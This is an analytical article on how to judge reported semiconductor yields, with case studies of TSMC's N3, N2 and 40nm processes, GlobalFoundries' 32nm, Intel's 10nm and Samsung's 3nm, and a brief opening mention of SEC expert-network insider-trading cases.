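By February 2012 the SEC had charged 22 defendants over illicit gains of nearly $110 million. One was John Kinnucan, whose firm claimed to offer legitimate research but typically passed on inside information, according to SEC (2012). K&L Gates' *SEC's Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert* (2022) reports that in 2022 SEC staff were still finding investment advisers that failed to log their calls with experts or review the notes. Without a log, an adviser may also not notice that two of its analysts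 have spoken to the same expert.

### TSMC's N3 process: 80%, 55% or 70%?

Rumours about N3, TSMC's first 3nm process, began before mass production. The Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes reported serious yield problems, while TSMC said N3 was "on track with good progress", according to *TSMC 3nm Yield Problems May Derail AMD's CPU Plans* in Tom's Hardware.

TSMC marked the start of 3nm volume production with a ceremony on 29 December 2022 (TSMC, 2022). Its chairman, Mark Liu, said there that 3nm yields were comparable to 5nm yields, according to The Sun Daily's *TSMC starts volume production of 3NM chips* (2022). He gave no number, and he could have meant 5nm yields at the same stage or after two more years of improvement. Notebookcheck wrote that the comparison might put 3nm at nearly 80%, a figure that may go back to the 80% average TSMC had reported in 2019 for a tiny 5nm test chip.

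In March 2023, *TSMC's 3-nm progress report* (Ahmad, 2023) cited "early reports" that N3's yield could be as high as 80%. PhoneArena's *TSMC's 3nm yield reportedly at 80%* turned this upper limit into a yield "in the 80% area" and explained that 80 of every 100 chips passed quality control. TSMC had said publicly only that two processes were similar.

In April 2023 Brett Simpson of Arete Research gave the trade publication EE Times a report that put N3 yields for Apple's A17 and M3 processors at around 55%. He called this healthy for such an early stage and expected yields to rise by at least five percentage points each quarter. MacDailyNews' *TSMC struggles to fabricate enough 3nm Apple Silicon chips* (2023) reprints long extracts. Simpson put the size of the A17, a phone chip, at 100 to 110 mm² and that of the M3, a laptop chip, at 135 to 150 mm².

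Two dies of such different sizes are unlikely to have the same yield. If 55% is right for a 105 mm² A17, the Poisson model implies 0.57 defects per cm² and a yield of about 44% for an M3 in the middle of Simpson's range. If 55% is right for the M3, the A17 would yield about 64%. So the 55% is probably a rounded average, or an estimate for one of the two chips.

EE Times also described "a yield of around 620 chips per wafer" for the A17. The formula for gross dies gives 579 to 640 for a die of that size, so 620 must be the number of dies that fit on the wafer, including defective ones. At a 55% yield, about 340 would work.

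TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had said a week earlier that N3 was in "high-volume production with good yield", according to MacRumors' *TSMC Struggling to Make Enough 3-Nanometer Chips for Apple* (2023). His statement is consistent with Simpson's view that the yield was good for its stage.

A 55% yield usually means that most wafers contain both good and bad dies, but other sites soon misreported the estimate as a share of whole wafers. Wccftech wrote that nearly half of the wafers would count as a bad batch and that Apple was paying only for the good batches. PhoneArena's *Apple paying TSMC special rate for 3nm A17 Bionic, M3 production*, which cited EE Times via Wccftech, said that a bit less than half of the wafers were unusable. The shared mistake makes it easy to see that one article copied the other, which is much harder to tell when the copied information is correct.

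In July TechNode presented the 55% as TSMC's current yield, though Simpson's forecast implied about 60% by then. TechNode also warned that TSMC might lose customers to Samsung, which had reported 60% to 70% on its 3nm process. But Samsung's figure may have referred to small cryptocurrency-mining chips. A 65% yield on a 20 mm² mining chip would mean nearly four times as many defects per cm² as Simpson's estimate implies for TSMC.

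In August, Ma reported on Apple's payment terms for The Information in *How Apple Will Save Billions of Dollars on Chips for New iPhone*. According to TechNode, the report said that about 70% of TSMC's early 3nm dies worked, although the share varied by chip and tended to rise over time. Simpson had expected yields to reach 70% only in early 2024. TSMC may have improved faster than he predicted, or the 70% may have referred to a smaller die or a less demanding test.

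The evidence for the payment terms is stronger than the evidence for either yield. Simpson and The Information both reported that Apple was paying only for good dies. According to MacRumors, Ming-Chi Kuo agreed, though he disputed that this was a special deal.

Apple's phone sales that autumn couldn't settle the question either, because TSMC could have made enough chips at either yield. At 620 dies per wafer, 50 million good chips would take about 147,000 wafers at a 55% yield or about 115,000 at 70%. In May 2025 the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz put TSMC's 3nm yield at 90%, according to TrendForce's *Samsung's 3nm Yield Reportedly Stuck at 50%, Far Behind TSMC's 90%* (2025). That figure is plausible after more than two years of production, but it doesn't show who was right in 2023.

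### TSMC's N2 process: 60% of what?

In early December 2024 the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times reported that trial production of TSMC's 2nm process, N2, had reached a yield above 60% at the company's Baoshan fab. The newspaper cited supply-chain sources, according to TweakTown's *TSMC's new 2nm chip yields are 'better than expected' in trial runs*. Pat Gelsinger, who had just left as Intel's chief executive, objected that "speaking about yield as a % isn't appropriate" without giving the die size, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Trial Yield Reportedly Exceeds 60%*.

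Gelsinger was right, although he had an interest in questioning good news about Intel's main rival. If the 60% referred to a memory test chip of about 22 mm² rather than a 100 mm² phone processor, the phone processor would yield only 10% under the Poisson model. The figure seems more likely to refer to the larger die. TSMC's N2 memory had already averaged about 70% in March 2024, so a 60% memory yield in December would have been a decline unless the leaked figure was old.

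Technology sites judged the same number differently. Sohail called it a phenomenal result for such an early stage in *TSMC Achieves New Milestone With Its 2nm Process*. PhoneArena's *TSMC's test run of 2nm chips* called it just short of the 70% that mass production typically needs. Both could be right, since the first compared N2 with other processes at the trial stage and the second compared it with processes ready for production.

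By the end of the month the source had become vaguer. TrendForce's *Apple May Delay Adopting TSMC's 2nm Node* (2024) attributed the 60% to "industry sources" without naming Liberty Times. For its main story, about Apple's plans, it relied on Taiwan's Commercial Times, which had cited Wccftech and the Chinese site MyDrivers. These foreign websites often rewrite the Taiwanese press, so a rumour that started in Taiwan could easily be reported there again as if it had been confirmed abroad.

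In January 2025, coverage of TSMC's 2nm process mixed up the yield with a number of wafers. TechNode's *TSMC completes risk production of 2nm process with 5000 wafers* (2025) cites an Economic Daily News report that TSMC had finished a limited run of about 5,000 wafers at Baoshan. But T0@st, in *TSMC Reportedly Ahead of Schedule with 2 nm Trial Production*, described Baoshan's targeted output as 5,000 wafers per month at a 60% yield. A reader could take the 60% as a goal TSMC hadn't reached yet.

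TSMC said vaguely in an early 2025 earnings report that N2's performance and yields were meeting or exceeding expectations, according to Taiwan News. Ming-Chi Kuo then claimed that trial yields were well above 60%, as Sohail reported in *TSMC's 2nm Trial Production Yields Are 'Now Well Above' 60 Percent*. TechPowerUp took this to mean that TSMC was more than ready to increase production. Kuo may have had his own source, but he compared the yields with an already public number, so he could also have been updating the Liberty Times report.

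N2 went into volume production, and TSMC was still praising its yields in 2026. This fits the claim that trial production was going well, but it does little to confirm the 60% figure, because a process yielding 45% or 75% a year before mass production could have reached the same point.

### Grading a report

A reader can grade a reported yield on six criteria, giving up to two points for each. Suggested scores for the original N3 and N2 reports are below.

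| Criterion | What earns two points | Simpson's 55% for N3 | Liberty Times' 60% for N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-hand access | The source has seen the test results | 1: no stated source, but detailed knowledge of the chips and contract | 1: unnamed supply-chain sources |
| Product and test | The report names both | 1: names the chips but no test | 0: names neither |
| Date | The report says when the figure applied | 2: April 2023 | 1: "trial production" |
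| Motive | The source stands to lose by revealing it | 1: sells research to investors | 0: suppliers gain from good news about TSMC |
| Independent confirmation | A second source with its own access gives a similar figure for the same die | 1: The Information's 70%, four months later | 1: Kuo's "well above" 60% |
| Past accuracy | Several earlier yield claims proved right | 0: no published yields to check against | 0: no published yields to check against |
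| Total out of 12 | | 6 | 3 |

The scores are rough, and another reader might change some by a point. Different claims in the same report can also deserve different scores. Simpson's claim about Apple's payment terms would score higher than the 55% yield figure, because later reports supported it.

A rewrite can't score higher than the report it copies, and often scores lower. TechNode's July version of the 55% figure would lose both points for the date and drop to 4. Rewrites also don't count as confirmation. EE Times, MacDailyNews, MacRumors, Wccftech, PhoneArena and TechNode all published the 55% figure, but they all got it from Simpson. A second source is more convincing if it adds something the first lacked, such as a different die or a later date.

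Past accuracy is the hardest criterion to apply. A reader can check whether an analyst correctly predicted launch dates or prices, but those predictions may come from different contacts than the analyst's yield figures do.

Simpson's estimate scores 6 points, which is enough to use it as part of a wide range, perhaps 45% to 70% for an early N3 phone chip. The Liberty Times figure supports only the weaker conclusion that N2 was probably not in serious trouble in late 2024. Calculating a defect density or the cost of a chip from that figure would require guessing the die size first.

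## How were earlier yield crises detected from outside?

Past crises in which a company eventually admitted low yields show how well outsiders' methods work. Three of the best known involved TSMC's 40nm process in 2009, GlobalFoundries' 32nm process in 2011 and Intel's 10nm process from 2015 to 2019. In all three, signs of trouble appeared between a few weeks and almost three years before anyone publicly blamed yield. Outsiders found it much harder to work out what share of chips were failing, and a credible percentage emerged only for TSMC.

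### TSMC's 40nm process

The first sign was product delays. Cooley (2012), in *Clueless TSMC Exec invokes 40 nm fiasco to explain 28 nm yields!*, reprints an anonymous chip engineer's chronology, in which the rumoured date for the first 40nm chips slipped from late 2008 to January 2009, then to March. On 9 February 2009 the journalist Charlie Demerjian reported that the process had leakage problems and would save little or no power. His report pointed to poor parametric yield but gave no yield figure.

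On 30 April TSMC's chief executive, Rick Tsai, told investors that 40nm was "ramping very fast, ramping well". When an analyst asked about talk of yield problems, Tsai conceded "some difficulty in the yields" but said TSMC understood the cause and had put all the fixes into production, according to TSMC's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2009 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2009). This admission came 11 weeks after Demerjian's report, and perhaps only because the analyst asked. Tsai also expected 40nm to provide about 2% of revenue in the second quarter. In July TSMC reported only that 40nm had exceeded 1% of wafer sales, so 40nm probably missed that forecast.

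Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, replaced Tsai as chief executive in June. On 1 July the investment bank FBR Capital Markets estimated that 40nm yields were as low as 20% to 30%, and suggested that this might explain the change. At the end of the month a senior vice president, Mark Liu, told investors that the average yield had roughly doubled in three months. The call's transcript, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2009 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (TSMC, 2009), contains no percentage, but *TSMC claims 40nm yields have improved to 60 percent* (De Maesschalck, 2009) reports that Chang said yields had risen from 30% to 60%. Several analysts on the call mentioned a meeting earlier that day, where Chang may have given those figures.

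FBR's estimate was therefore close to the yield in April. By July it was probably out of date, because a yield rising steadily from 30% to 60% would have reached about 50% by the start of the month. FBR's theory about the management change was partly right. In Acquired's podcast interview *TSMC Founder Morris Chang* (2025), Chang named 40nm as one of several problems he had to deal with, but said the immediate trigger was Tsai's decision to lay off 600 to 700 employees.

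On 6 August, NVIDIA (2009), TSMC's biggest 40nm customer, told investors that new 40nm graphics chips were in full volume shipment and would help raise its margins. Yet Chang recalled that the 40nm problem had hurt Nvidia most. About a month after he returned as chief executive, he arranged to visit Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and offered more than $100 million to settle the matter. If Chang remembered the timing correctly, Nvidia had probably accepted the money before the August call. The payment may also have covered a separate dispute over quality. DIGITIMES's *40nm crisis* puts the payment at hundreds of millions of dollars, but Chang's figure is better evidence.

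### The 40nm problem returns

That autumn AMD couldn't make enough of its new Radeon HD 5800 and 5700 graphics chips. APH Networks' *AMD Vows to Improve Availability of ATI Radeon HD 5000 Graphics Cards* (2009) blamed low 40nm yields, but AMD's chief executive, Dirk Meyer, said that TSMC had "made good progress" and described the shortage as normal for a popular new product.

Nine days later, on 29 October, TSMC (2009) told investors that new problems had appeared. Chang blamed tool and chamber matching. A fab processes wafers in many chambers that should all behave identically, and TSMC had installed a lot of new equipment to raise output quickly. If one chamber etches a layer slightly too deeply, dies from that chamber may fail while dies from another work. CDRinfo's *TSMC CEO Admits 40nm Yield Issues* (2009) reports that, after a month of rumours, Chang admitted the yield had fallen to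 40%. He promised to solve the problem within the quarter, according to Sung and Shen's *TSMC 40nm yield issues resurface, CEO promises fix by year-end*.

Chang also said the problem had lowered TSMC's gross margin by about 1.5 percentage points in the third quarter, which lets an outsider estimate its severity without a yield figure. Revenue that quarter was NT$89.9 billion, so the problem cost about NT$1.35 billion. Wafers made on 40nm and the closely related 45nm process provided about 4% of wafer sales, or roughly NT$3.2 billion, so the cost was about 40% of the revenue from those wafers. TSMC's forecasts for the fourth quarter implied that this share would fall to a little over 20%. An outsider can't convert either percentage into a yield, because TSMC didn't say how much of the cost came from scrapped wafers, extra processing or credits to customers.

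An investor who looked only at TSMC's company-wide gross margin would have missed all this. The margin rose from 46.2% to 47.7% during the quarter because the fabs were much busier.

Customers spoke openly only after TSMC did. On 5 November Huang said Nvidia had ended the quarter several million chips short, which might have cost it $50 million to $100 million in sales. In NVIDIA's *Q3 2010 Earnings Call Transcript* (2009), he called improving the yield the company's "number one strategic objective". AMD confirmed the ramp-up trouble the next day, and PC makers were delaying shipments, according to CIO's *AMD graphics chip shortage hitting PC vendors*. In *AMD Graphics Chip Shortage Hits PC Vendors*, CWmike quoted an AMD spokesman who said the chip's design was sound and the difficulty was getting TSMC "to a point where they can yield".

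Low yield was probably not the only reason for the shortage. TSMC had planned to make about 30,000 40nm wafers in the third quarter. If each had room for 400 dies, a fall in yield from 60% to 40% would have cut the supply to all its customers by 2.4 million chips, and Nvidia alone was missing several million. Nvidia had also run out of high-end graphics chips made on the older 55nm process, even though yields there had improved. Its finance chief said demand had grown faster than anyone expected and new orders took 12 to 13 weeks to produce.

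Liu also told investors in July that yields varied widely between products, mainly because some circuit layouts were harder to manufacture. LaPedus (2009) later reported in *Analysts* that Altera, which made programmable chips on the same process, was not having the same trouble. Someone who asked only Altera would have missed the problem with 40nm yields.

### How long did the 40nm problem last?

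The recovery was harder to date than the start of the problem. APH Networks' *Yields for 40nm Still Below 70%* (2010) reports that TSMC officially put yields at about 60% in November 2009, and cites a DigiTimes report from January 2010, based on industry sources, that they were still below 70%. A week after the DigiTimes report, Liu said that TSMC had solved the chamber problem and that 40nm yields were about level with those of the older 65nm process, according to De Maesschalck's *TSMC* (2010).

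| Date | Reported 40nm yield | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 30% | Chang, looking back in July |
| July 2009 | 60% | Chang |
| October 2009 | 40% | Chang |
| November 2009 | About 60% | TSMC |
| Early January 2010 | Below 70% | Unnamed industry sources |
| Late January 2010 | About the same as 65nm | Liu |

None of these reports identifies the die or test used, so the figures are better evidence of whether yields were rising or falling than of their level. Liu's claim is also hard to reconcile with the financial results. On 28 January, TSMC (2010) said that gross margins on 40nm and 45nm were still below the company average, although it made about the same margin on almost every process. Lower yields or the cost of new equipment could have caused the remaining gap.

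Chips stayed scarce long after TSMC declared the problem solved. The day after reports of Liu's statement, *AMD Constrained on 40 nm GPUs From TSMC* (Lammers, 2010) described AMD's supply as still "heavily constrained", although Meyer said yields were improving. Nvidia's next results, quoted by TechPowerUp, also reported much better yields but too few chips. By late February, Softpedia's *Supplies currently constrained not by yields but by equipment* (2010) blamed a lack of equipment. AMD still couldn't meet demand for the same Radeon chips in the third quarter of 2010, according to APH Networks' *ATI Still Suffers from TSMC's 40nm Problems* (2010). Anyone judging yield by these shortages would have thought the crisis lasted at least eight months longer than TSMC said it did.

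TSMC's explanations for the original problem were fairly consistent. In July 2009 Liu mentioned three big changes from 65nm: immersion lithography (printing circuits through a layer of water), a new insulating material between the wires, and silicon germanium in the transistors. *TSMC on 40nm and 28nm yield issues* (Edwards, 2010) reports that in March 2010 the head of research, Shang-yi Chiang, blamed the first two. The chamber problem was a separate, later failure. *Why is TSMC still having 40nm woes?* (SemiAccurate, 2010) argues that TSMC should have caught it within hours instead of months.

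The best evidence in this case came from TSMC's own earnings calls, especially when analysts asked specific questions based on rumours. Late products and press reports were the earliest warning, but only the company could say whether the yield was 30% or 60%.

### GlobalFoundries' 32nm process

GlobalFoundries made AMD's processors at a fab in Dresden. The company was private at the time and didn't have to publish quarterly results, so outsiders had to rely on AMD for information.

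In April 2011, AMD's amended contract with GlobalFoundries introduced payment per good die on 32nm. This was the first public hint that AMD worried about the yield, though a weak one, because a customer may want such terms on any new process. Lal Shimpi (2011), in *AMD Confirms 32nm Yield Issues at Global Foundries*, writes that rumours of poor yields had also been circulating for a while.

AMD confirmed the yield problems on 28 September, when it cut its forecast for third-quarter revenue growth from about 10% to between 4% and 6%. AMD (2011) blamed the shortfall mainly on "yield, ramp and manufacturing issues" in Dresden, which had limited supplies of Llano, a processor with built-in graphics. It also cut its forecast for gross margin from about 47% to between 44% and 45%. The admission came almost six months after the new contract.

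The announcement also mentioned a shortage of older 45nm chips, which AMD attributed to the difficulty of sharing equipment between the 45nm and 32nm processes. GlobalFoundries may have been running extra 32nm wafers to make up for bad dies, leaving less machine time for 45nm. If so, an outsider could have seen the effects of low 32nm yields in the supply of 45nm chips.

Calculating the yield from AMD's lower margin would have been a mistake, because under the new contract GlobalFoundries bore the direct cost of bad 32nm dies. APH Networks' *AMD Beats Own Revenue Forecast Despite of 32nm Chip Shortages* (2011) explains that AMD's margin fell because it had fewer of its newest chips to sell. If AMD had paid by the wafer, the same yield would probably have hurt its margin more.

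The revenue forecast is only slightly more useful for estimating the size of the problem. With growth of 5% instead of 10%, AMD's revenue would be about 4.5% below plan. Suppose Llano was meant to provide 20% of revenue, and its low yield caused the whole shortfall. AMD would then have received about 23% fewer Llano chips than planned. If AMD had planned for a yield of 70%, the actual yield would have been about 54%, but if it had planned for 50%, the actual yield would have been about 39%. AMD kept the target secret, so outsiders couldn't choose between these estimates.

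AMD's actual revenue was $1.69 billion, above the reduced forecast but below the original one. The company again blamed 32nm, and neither it nor GlobalFoundries published a yield. The two companies switched to negotiated wafer prices in March 2012, perhaps because AMD had become confident enough in the yield to take on more of the risk, or because GlobalFoundries refused to keep paying for bad dies.

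AMD's forecast cut was still the best evidence by far, because AMD depended on the foundry it was blaming and owned about 9.6% of it, according to its next earnings call (AMD, 2011). Even so, AMD might have found it easier to blame a supplier than to admit its own mistakes.

### Intel's 10nm process

Intel had planned to launch 10nm processors in 2016. On an earnings call in July 2015, its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, postponed them to the second half of 2017 and added another generation of 14nm chips to fill the gap. He said printing smaller features was becoming harder and took more steps. Extra steps tend to reduce yield, but Krzanich didn't say yield had caused the delay.

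In January 2017 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, showed a laptop with a 10nm processor, code-named Cannon Lake, and said the chip would ship by the end of the year. In January 2018 Intel announced that it had shipped 10nm chips in low volume in 2017. No laptop using one was on general sale, so outsiders had good reason to doubt that the process was ready.

On 26 April 2018, 33 months after the first announced delay, Krzanich admitted that 10nm yields were improving more slowly than Intel had expected, and moved volume production from the second half of 2018 to an unspecified time in 2019. He explained that Intel had tried to pack in 2.7 times as many transistors as on 14nm, and that some features needed four, five or six rounds of patterning.

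Outsiders did not find a Cannon Lake chip in a shop until May. It was the dual-core Core i3-8121U, in a cheap Lenovo laptop sold in China. Intel had disabled the chip's graphics, so Lenovo had to add a separate graphics chip from AMD. Many observers took this as proof of a terrible yield.

Outside observers were right that the yield was poor, but random defects alone can't easily explain the missing graphics. The die measured about 70 mm². If the graphics took up 40% of it and there were 2 defects per cm², the Poisson model predicts that 43% of dies would have no defects outside the graphics, and that 57% of those would also have working graphics. Intel could have sold these fully working dies as a better version. For only 1% of graphics units to work, the defect density would have to be about 16 per cm², and then only about one die in 1,000 would have a working processor. The cause seems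 more likely to have been a systematic problem with the graphics circuits, a design error, or graphics that ran too slowly or used too much power. Intel might also have decided that it was making too few chips to justify supporting the graphics.

TechInsights took the processor apart in June. It found about 100 million transistors per mm² in the densest logic, as Intel had promised, and cobalt in some of the finest wiring. This showed that Intel hadn't secretly loosened the design to ship a chip, though a teardown can't reveal the yield.

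In July Intel narrowed its timetable, saying that 10nm computers would be in shops for the 2019 holiday season. On 22 October Demerjian's site, SemiAccurate, reported that Intel had cancelled the process. Intel denied the report the same day and said that yields were improving in line with its July timetable. It launched Ice Lake, a family of 10nm laptop processors, in August 2019, and laptops using them reached shops that autumn.

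Intel's denial therefore held up, although SemiAccurate was partly right about the state of the process. Intel made only one minor processor on the original version and used a revised one for Ice Lake. A reader in October 2018 could reasonably have believed that 10nm was in serious trouble without believing that Intel had given up on it.

Repeated delays were the best early evidence of Intel's 10nm yield problems. A single delay could have had many causes, but by April 2018 Intel had been postponing large-scale production for almost three years while supposedly close to finishing the process. Its accounts were much less useful as a warning, because large sales of profitable 14nm chips brought revenue to a record in 2018. Intel also had no outside 10nm customer that would have needed to explain a shortage.

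### Which warnings came first?

The table shows the time between the first public sign of a yield problem and the first public admission of it. TSMC appears twice because its yield fell again after the first recovery.

| Crisis | First outside sign | First admission | Gap | Did anyone publish a credible yield? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 40nm, first problem | Report of leakage, February 2009 | TSMC, April 2009 | 11 weeks | Yes, in July 2009 |
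| TSMC 40nm, second problem | Rumours and shortages, September to October 2009 | TSMC, October 2009 | About a month | Yes, the same month |
| GlobalFoundries 32nm | New payment terms, April 2011 | AMD, September 2011 | Almost six months | No |
| Intel 10nm | First announced delay, July 2015 | Intel, April 2018 | 33 months | No |

The length of the gaps depends on what counts as a sign. The anonymous engineer's chronology dates the rumours of delayed 40nm chips to July 2008, and counting from then would lengthen TSMC's first gap to almost ten months. Counting only AMD's forecast cut would remove GlobalFoundries' gap. But Intel's gap was the longest under any reasonable choice, perhaps because Intel could keep selling older chips and didn't have to explain itself to outside customers.

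Customers sometimes reveal yield problems before manufacturers do. AMD disclosed GlobalFoundries' problem first, after it missed its forecast in 2011 and had to give investors a reason. TSMC, however, admitted its 40nm problem more than six months before Nvidia discussed it in detail. Nvidia's revenue was above its forecast in both quarters it reported during the crisis, so it had no shortfall to explain. A customer's accounts are therefore most likely to reveal a problem when the affected chip is important enough to cause a missed forecast. A customer negotiating compensation, or asking for a larger share of scarce wafers, has good reason to stay quiet.

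### The alarms people forget

These cases make early warnings look more reliable than they are, because all three processes were in trouble. Suppose 20 new processes enter production and five have serious yield problems. Rumours of trouble appear for all five, but also for ten of the healthy ones. Someone who studies only the five crises will find a warning for each, even though only five of the 15 warnings were right.

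One false alarm concerned TSMC's next process, 28nm. In January 2012 Mike Bryant, chief technology officer of the research firm Future Horizons, told a London conference that seven companies had ten designs in manufacture. According to Cooley, Bryant had heard of problems with six of them, but also said that "none of them work; no yield anyway". TechPowerUp reported that TSMC and GlobalFoundries had serious 28nm yield problems.

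TSMC replied that defect density was falling on schedule and was better than on 40nm at the same stage. Cooley found this unconvincing because 40nm had been such a disaster, and the comparison did set a low bar. But Bryant's strongest claim was already wrong, because AMD had put the Radeon HD 7970, a large graphics chip made on TSMC's 28nm process, on sale on 9 January, about two weeks before these reports. Chips made on 28nm were scarce for much of 2012, but by the end of the year the process provided about a fifth of TSMC's revenue.

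Bryant may still have been right that some customers had trouble. He blamed foundries for prematurely releasing cell libraries, the ready-made circuit blocks that designers use. A chip built from faulty blocks can fail on every wafer even if the fab makes it perfectly. From outside, a design error and a low yield can look the same, because in both cases the customer has no chips to sell. A good way to tell them apart is to check whether other customers' products on the same process are reaching shops in large numbers.

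## How accurate were reports of Samsung's 3nm yields?

Samsung started making 3nm chips in June 2022. Over the next three years, newspapers, brokers and unnamed insiders put the yield anywhere from single digits to "a perfect level", while Samsung mostly said it was stable. Some of these claims contradict each other, but others only seem to because they describe different chips on different versions of the process.

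The first version, SF3E, went into small chips for cryptocurrency miners, as a teardown confirmed in 2023. The second, SF3, went into a smartwatch chip in 2024 and later into the Exynos 2500, a phone processor that Samsung reportedly wanted for its Galaxy S25. Many reports give a yield for "3nm" without naming the version or the chip.

### Reports about the first version

The first low figure came in April 2022, when the South Korean outlet Business Post put the yield of early 3nm production at 10% to 20%, according to PhoneArena's *Yield on Samsung's 3nm chip production reportedly drops to a 10-20% range*. Ganti (2022) reports in *Poor yields could delay mass production of Samsung's 3nm parts* that Business Post also thought low yields might delay mass production. But on 30 June Samsung (2022) announced that production had started, on the schedule it had set. The on-time start doesn't show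 that the estimate was wrong, because a company that needs only a few chips can start production at almost any yield.

Taiwan's Commercial Times later put Samsung's 3nm yield at 20%. TweakTown's *Samsung bombs 3nm so bad, needs US firm to help* adds that Samsung had reportedly turned to the American company Silicon Frontline Technology to improve it.

In January 2023 an unnamed source told the Korea Economic Daily that the first version of Samsung's 3nm process had reached "a perfect level" of yield, but gave no number. The source also said that "we are now developing second-generation 3nm chips", and so probably worked for Samsung. The Taiwanese press was likewise hearing good news about its local company, TSMC. The article, KED Global's *Samsung’s 3 nm chip production yield rises sharply* (2023), mentions Taiwanese reports that TSMC's yield was up to 85%, but South Korean industry sources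 said it was 50% at most.

A yield figure of 60% to 70% appeared that spring. Farooqui (2023), in *Samsung hopes better 3nm yields can stop another historic profit decline*, attributes it to a Samsung earnings call and says it applied to "the development phases". If so, it may not describe any product on sale. It is doubtful that Samsung gave a number for SF3E. In July, Shilov (2023), in *Samsung Shipping First GAAFET Silicon; 3nm and 4nm Yields Are Improving*, wrote that Samsung had officially said only that SF3E was in high-volume production with stable yields. TechPowerUp instead connects the 60% to 70% figure with SF3, and recalls accusations in 2022 that Samsung had given customers fabricated yield figures to win their business.

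The broker Hi Investment & Securities estimated in July 2023 that SF3E's yield was above 60%. Some months later ChosunBiz, a South Korean business newspaper, also reported 60%, but said the figure applied only to a Chinese mining chip without the SRAM that most processors contain. Another source, familiar with Samsung's foundry business, told the newspaper that the yield was closer to 50%, according to TechPowerUp. The ChosunBiz report is the most useful one on SF3E because it identifies the kind of chip.

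### Reports about the second version

Samsung was making SF3 prototypes by January 2024 and hoped to reach a yield above 60% within six months, according to a Chosun Daily report cited in TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Trials 2nd Gen 3nm Chips, Aims for 60%+ Yield* (2024).

In March, the South Korean outlet Dealsite put Samsung's 3nm yield at 50% or a little more, and in May it put the SF3 yield at about 20%. Ganti (2024), in *Samsung Foundry's second-get 3 nm node supposedly afflicted by low yields*, points out that the March report didn't say which version of 3nm it meant. It probably meant SF3E, since the figure matches what ChosunBiz had heard about the mining chip. If it meant SF3, the yield had fallen by more than half in two months.

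The most detailed report, the Korea Times' *Samsung's mobile AP Exynos faces uncertain future* (September 2024), put the yield of the Exynos 2500 in single digits until the first quarter of that year. Domestic analysts assumed it had risen to nearly 20% in the second quarter. They may have based this on Dealsite's figure from May, so the two reports are not necessarily independent.

Two reports in November 2024 probably had the same origin. Matei (2024), in *Low 3nm chip yield might spell trouble for Samsung's Exynos 2500*, reports a 3nm yield below 20%, citing Korean media through the social media account Jukanlosreve. Gizmochina reports yields of 50% to 60% on SF3E and 20% on SF3, citing an article on Naver, a South Korean web portal that carries other outlets' articles. Samsung's target for both processes was reportedly 70%.

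The table lists the distinct claims. A dash means that the coverage includes no reply from Samsung.

| Date | First known source | Version and chip | Reported yield | Samsung's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Business Post | Early 3nm, before production | 10–20% | Yields were improving |
| Probably late 2022 | Commercial Times | Probably SF3E | 20% | — |
| January 2023 | Unnamed source in KED Global | SF3E | "A perfect level" | — |
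| Spring 2023 | Supposedly a Samsung earnings call | 3nm in development | 60–70% | Supposedly its own figure |
| July 2023 | Hi Investment & Securities | SF3E | Over 60% | "Stable yields" |
| About late 2023 | ChosunBiz | SF3E, mining chip | 60%, or about 50% | — |
| March 2024 | Dealsite | 3nm, version not given | 50% or a little more | — |
| May 2024 | Dealsite | SF3 | About 20% | "Stable performance and yield" (July) |
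| September 2024 | The Korea Times | SF3, Exynos 2500 | Single digits, then nearly 20% | Would concentrate on stable supply |
| Later in 2024 | Business Korea, via TechPowerUp | 3nm, version not given | 10–20% | — |
| November 2024 | Report on Naver | SF3E and SF3 | 50–60% and 20% | — |
| First half of 2025 | Industry estimates, via TechPowerUp | SF3 | About 40% | — |
| May 2025 | ChosunBiz | 3nm, version not given | 50% | — |

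### Can 60% and 20% both be right?

A yield of 60% on a mining chip and 20% on a phone processor may sound as if the second version of the process was much worse. Converting them to defect densities gives the opposite result. Suppose the mining chip measured 20 mm² and the Exynos 2500 measured 100 mm². Under the Poisson model:

- 60% on the mining chip implies −ln(0.60)/0.2 = 2.6 defects per cm²;
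- 20% on the phone processor implies −ln(0.20)/1.0 = 1.6 defects per cm².

Murphy's model gives 2.7 and 1.9 defects per cm², so the choice of model doesn't change which is higher. The two reported yields would imply the same defect density if the mining chip measured about 32 mm². Both reports can therefore be right, and the step from SF3E to SF3 may even have reduced the number of defects. At 2.6 defects per cm², a 100 mm² phone processor would yield about 8%, which fits The Korea Times' report of a single-digit yield.

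Samsung's own statement from July 2024 is also easier to believe given which chip it was making. *Samsung claims its 3nm chips have stable performance and yield* (Shaik, 2024) reports that executives at a company event said SF3 production was going as planned "based on stable performance and yield". The only SF3 product at the time was the Exynos W1000, the watch chip. If that die measured 25 mm², a process that gave the phone processor a 20% yield would have given the watch chip 67%. Samsung could therefore have been satisfied with the watch chip's yield even though the phone processor's was low.

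The 50% that ChosunBiz reported in May 2025 is harder to interpret. It probably referred to the Exynos 2500, because that chip was about to go on sale. If so, the yield had risen from 20% to 50% in about a year, and the defect density had fallen from 1.6 to 0.7 per cm². TrendForce's headline described the 3nm yield as stuck at 50%, which is a natural conclusion if the figure is compared with the 50% to 60% reported earlier for SF3E.

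These calculations assume that random defects caused every failure. If some of the rejected Exynos chips worked but ran too slowly, the real defect density was lower than 1.6.

### The rumour of 2,500 scrapped lots

On 25 June 2024, a rumour spread in the South Korean stock market that Samsung had to scrap 2,500 lots of SF3 wafers because of a defect. TrendForce's *Samsung Refutes Rumors Regarding 3nm Wafer Defects as Groundless* (2024), which cites the Chosun Daily, puts this at roughly 65,000 wafers and the supposed loss at 1 trillion won ($720 million).

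Samsung denied the rumour the next day. A spokesperson told DIGITIMES that the report was groundless, according to Fan and Lin's *Samsung denies rumored D accident in foundry processing that caused wafer losses*. The Chosun Daily reported a narrower denial, in which Samsung said that the claim about discarding all the wafers was unfounded and that it was still evaluating products from the affected line. If the newspaper reported this correctly, there was an affected line, and something may have gone wrong on a smaller scale.

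A wafer spends months in the fab, so a fault that engineers find late can affect more than one month's production. This weakens the objection from industry insiders, who doubted the numbers because Samsung could process fewer than 60,000 3nm wafers a month.

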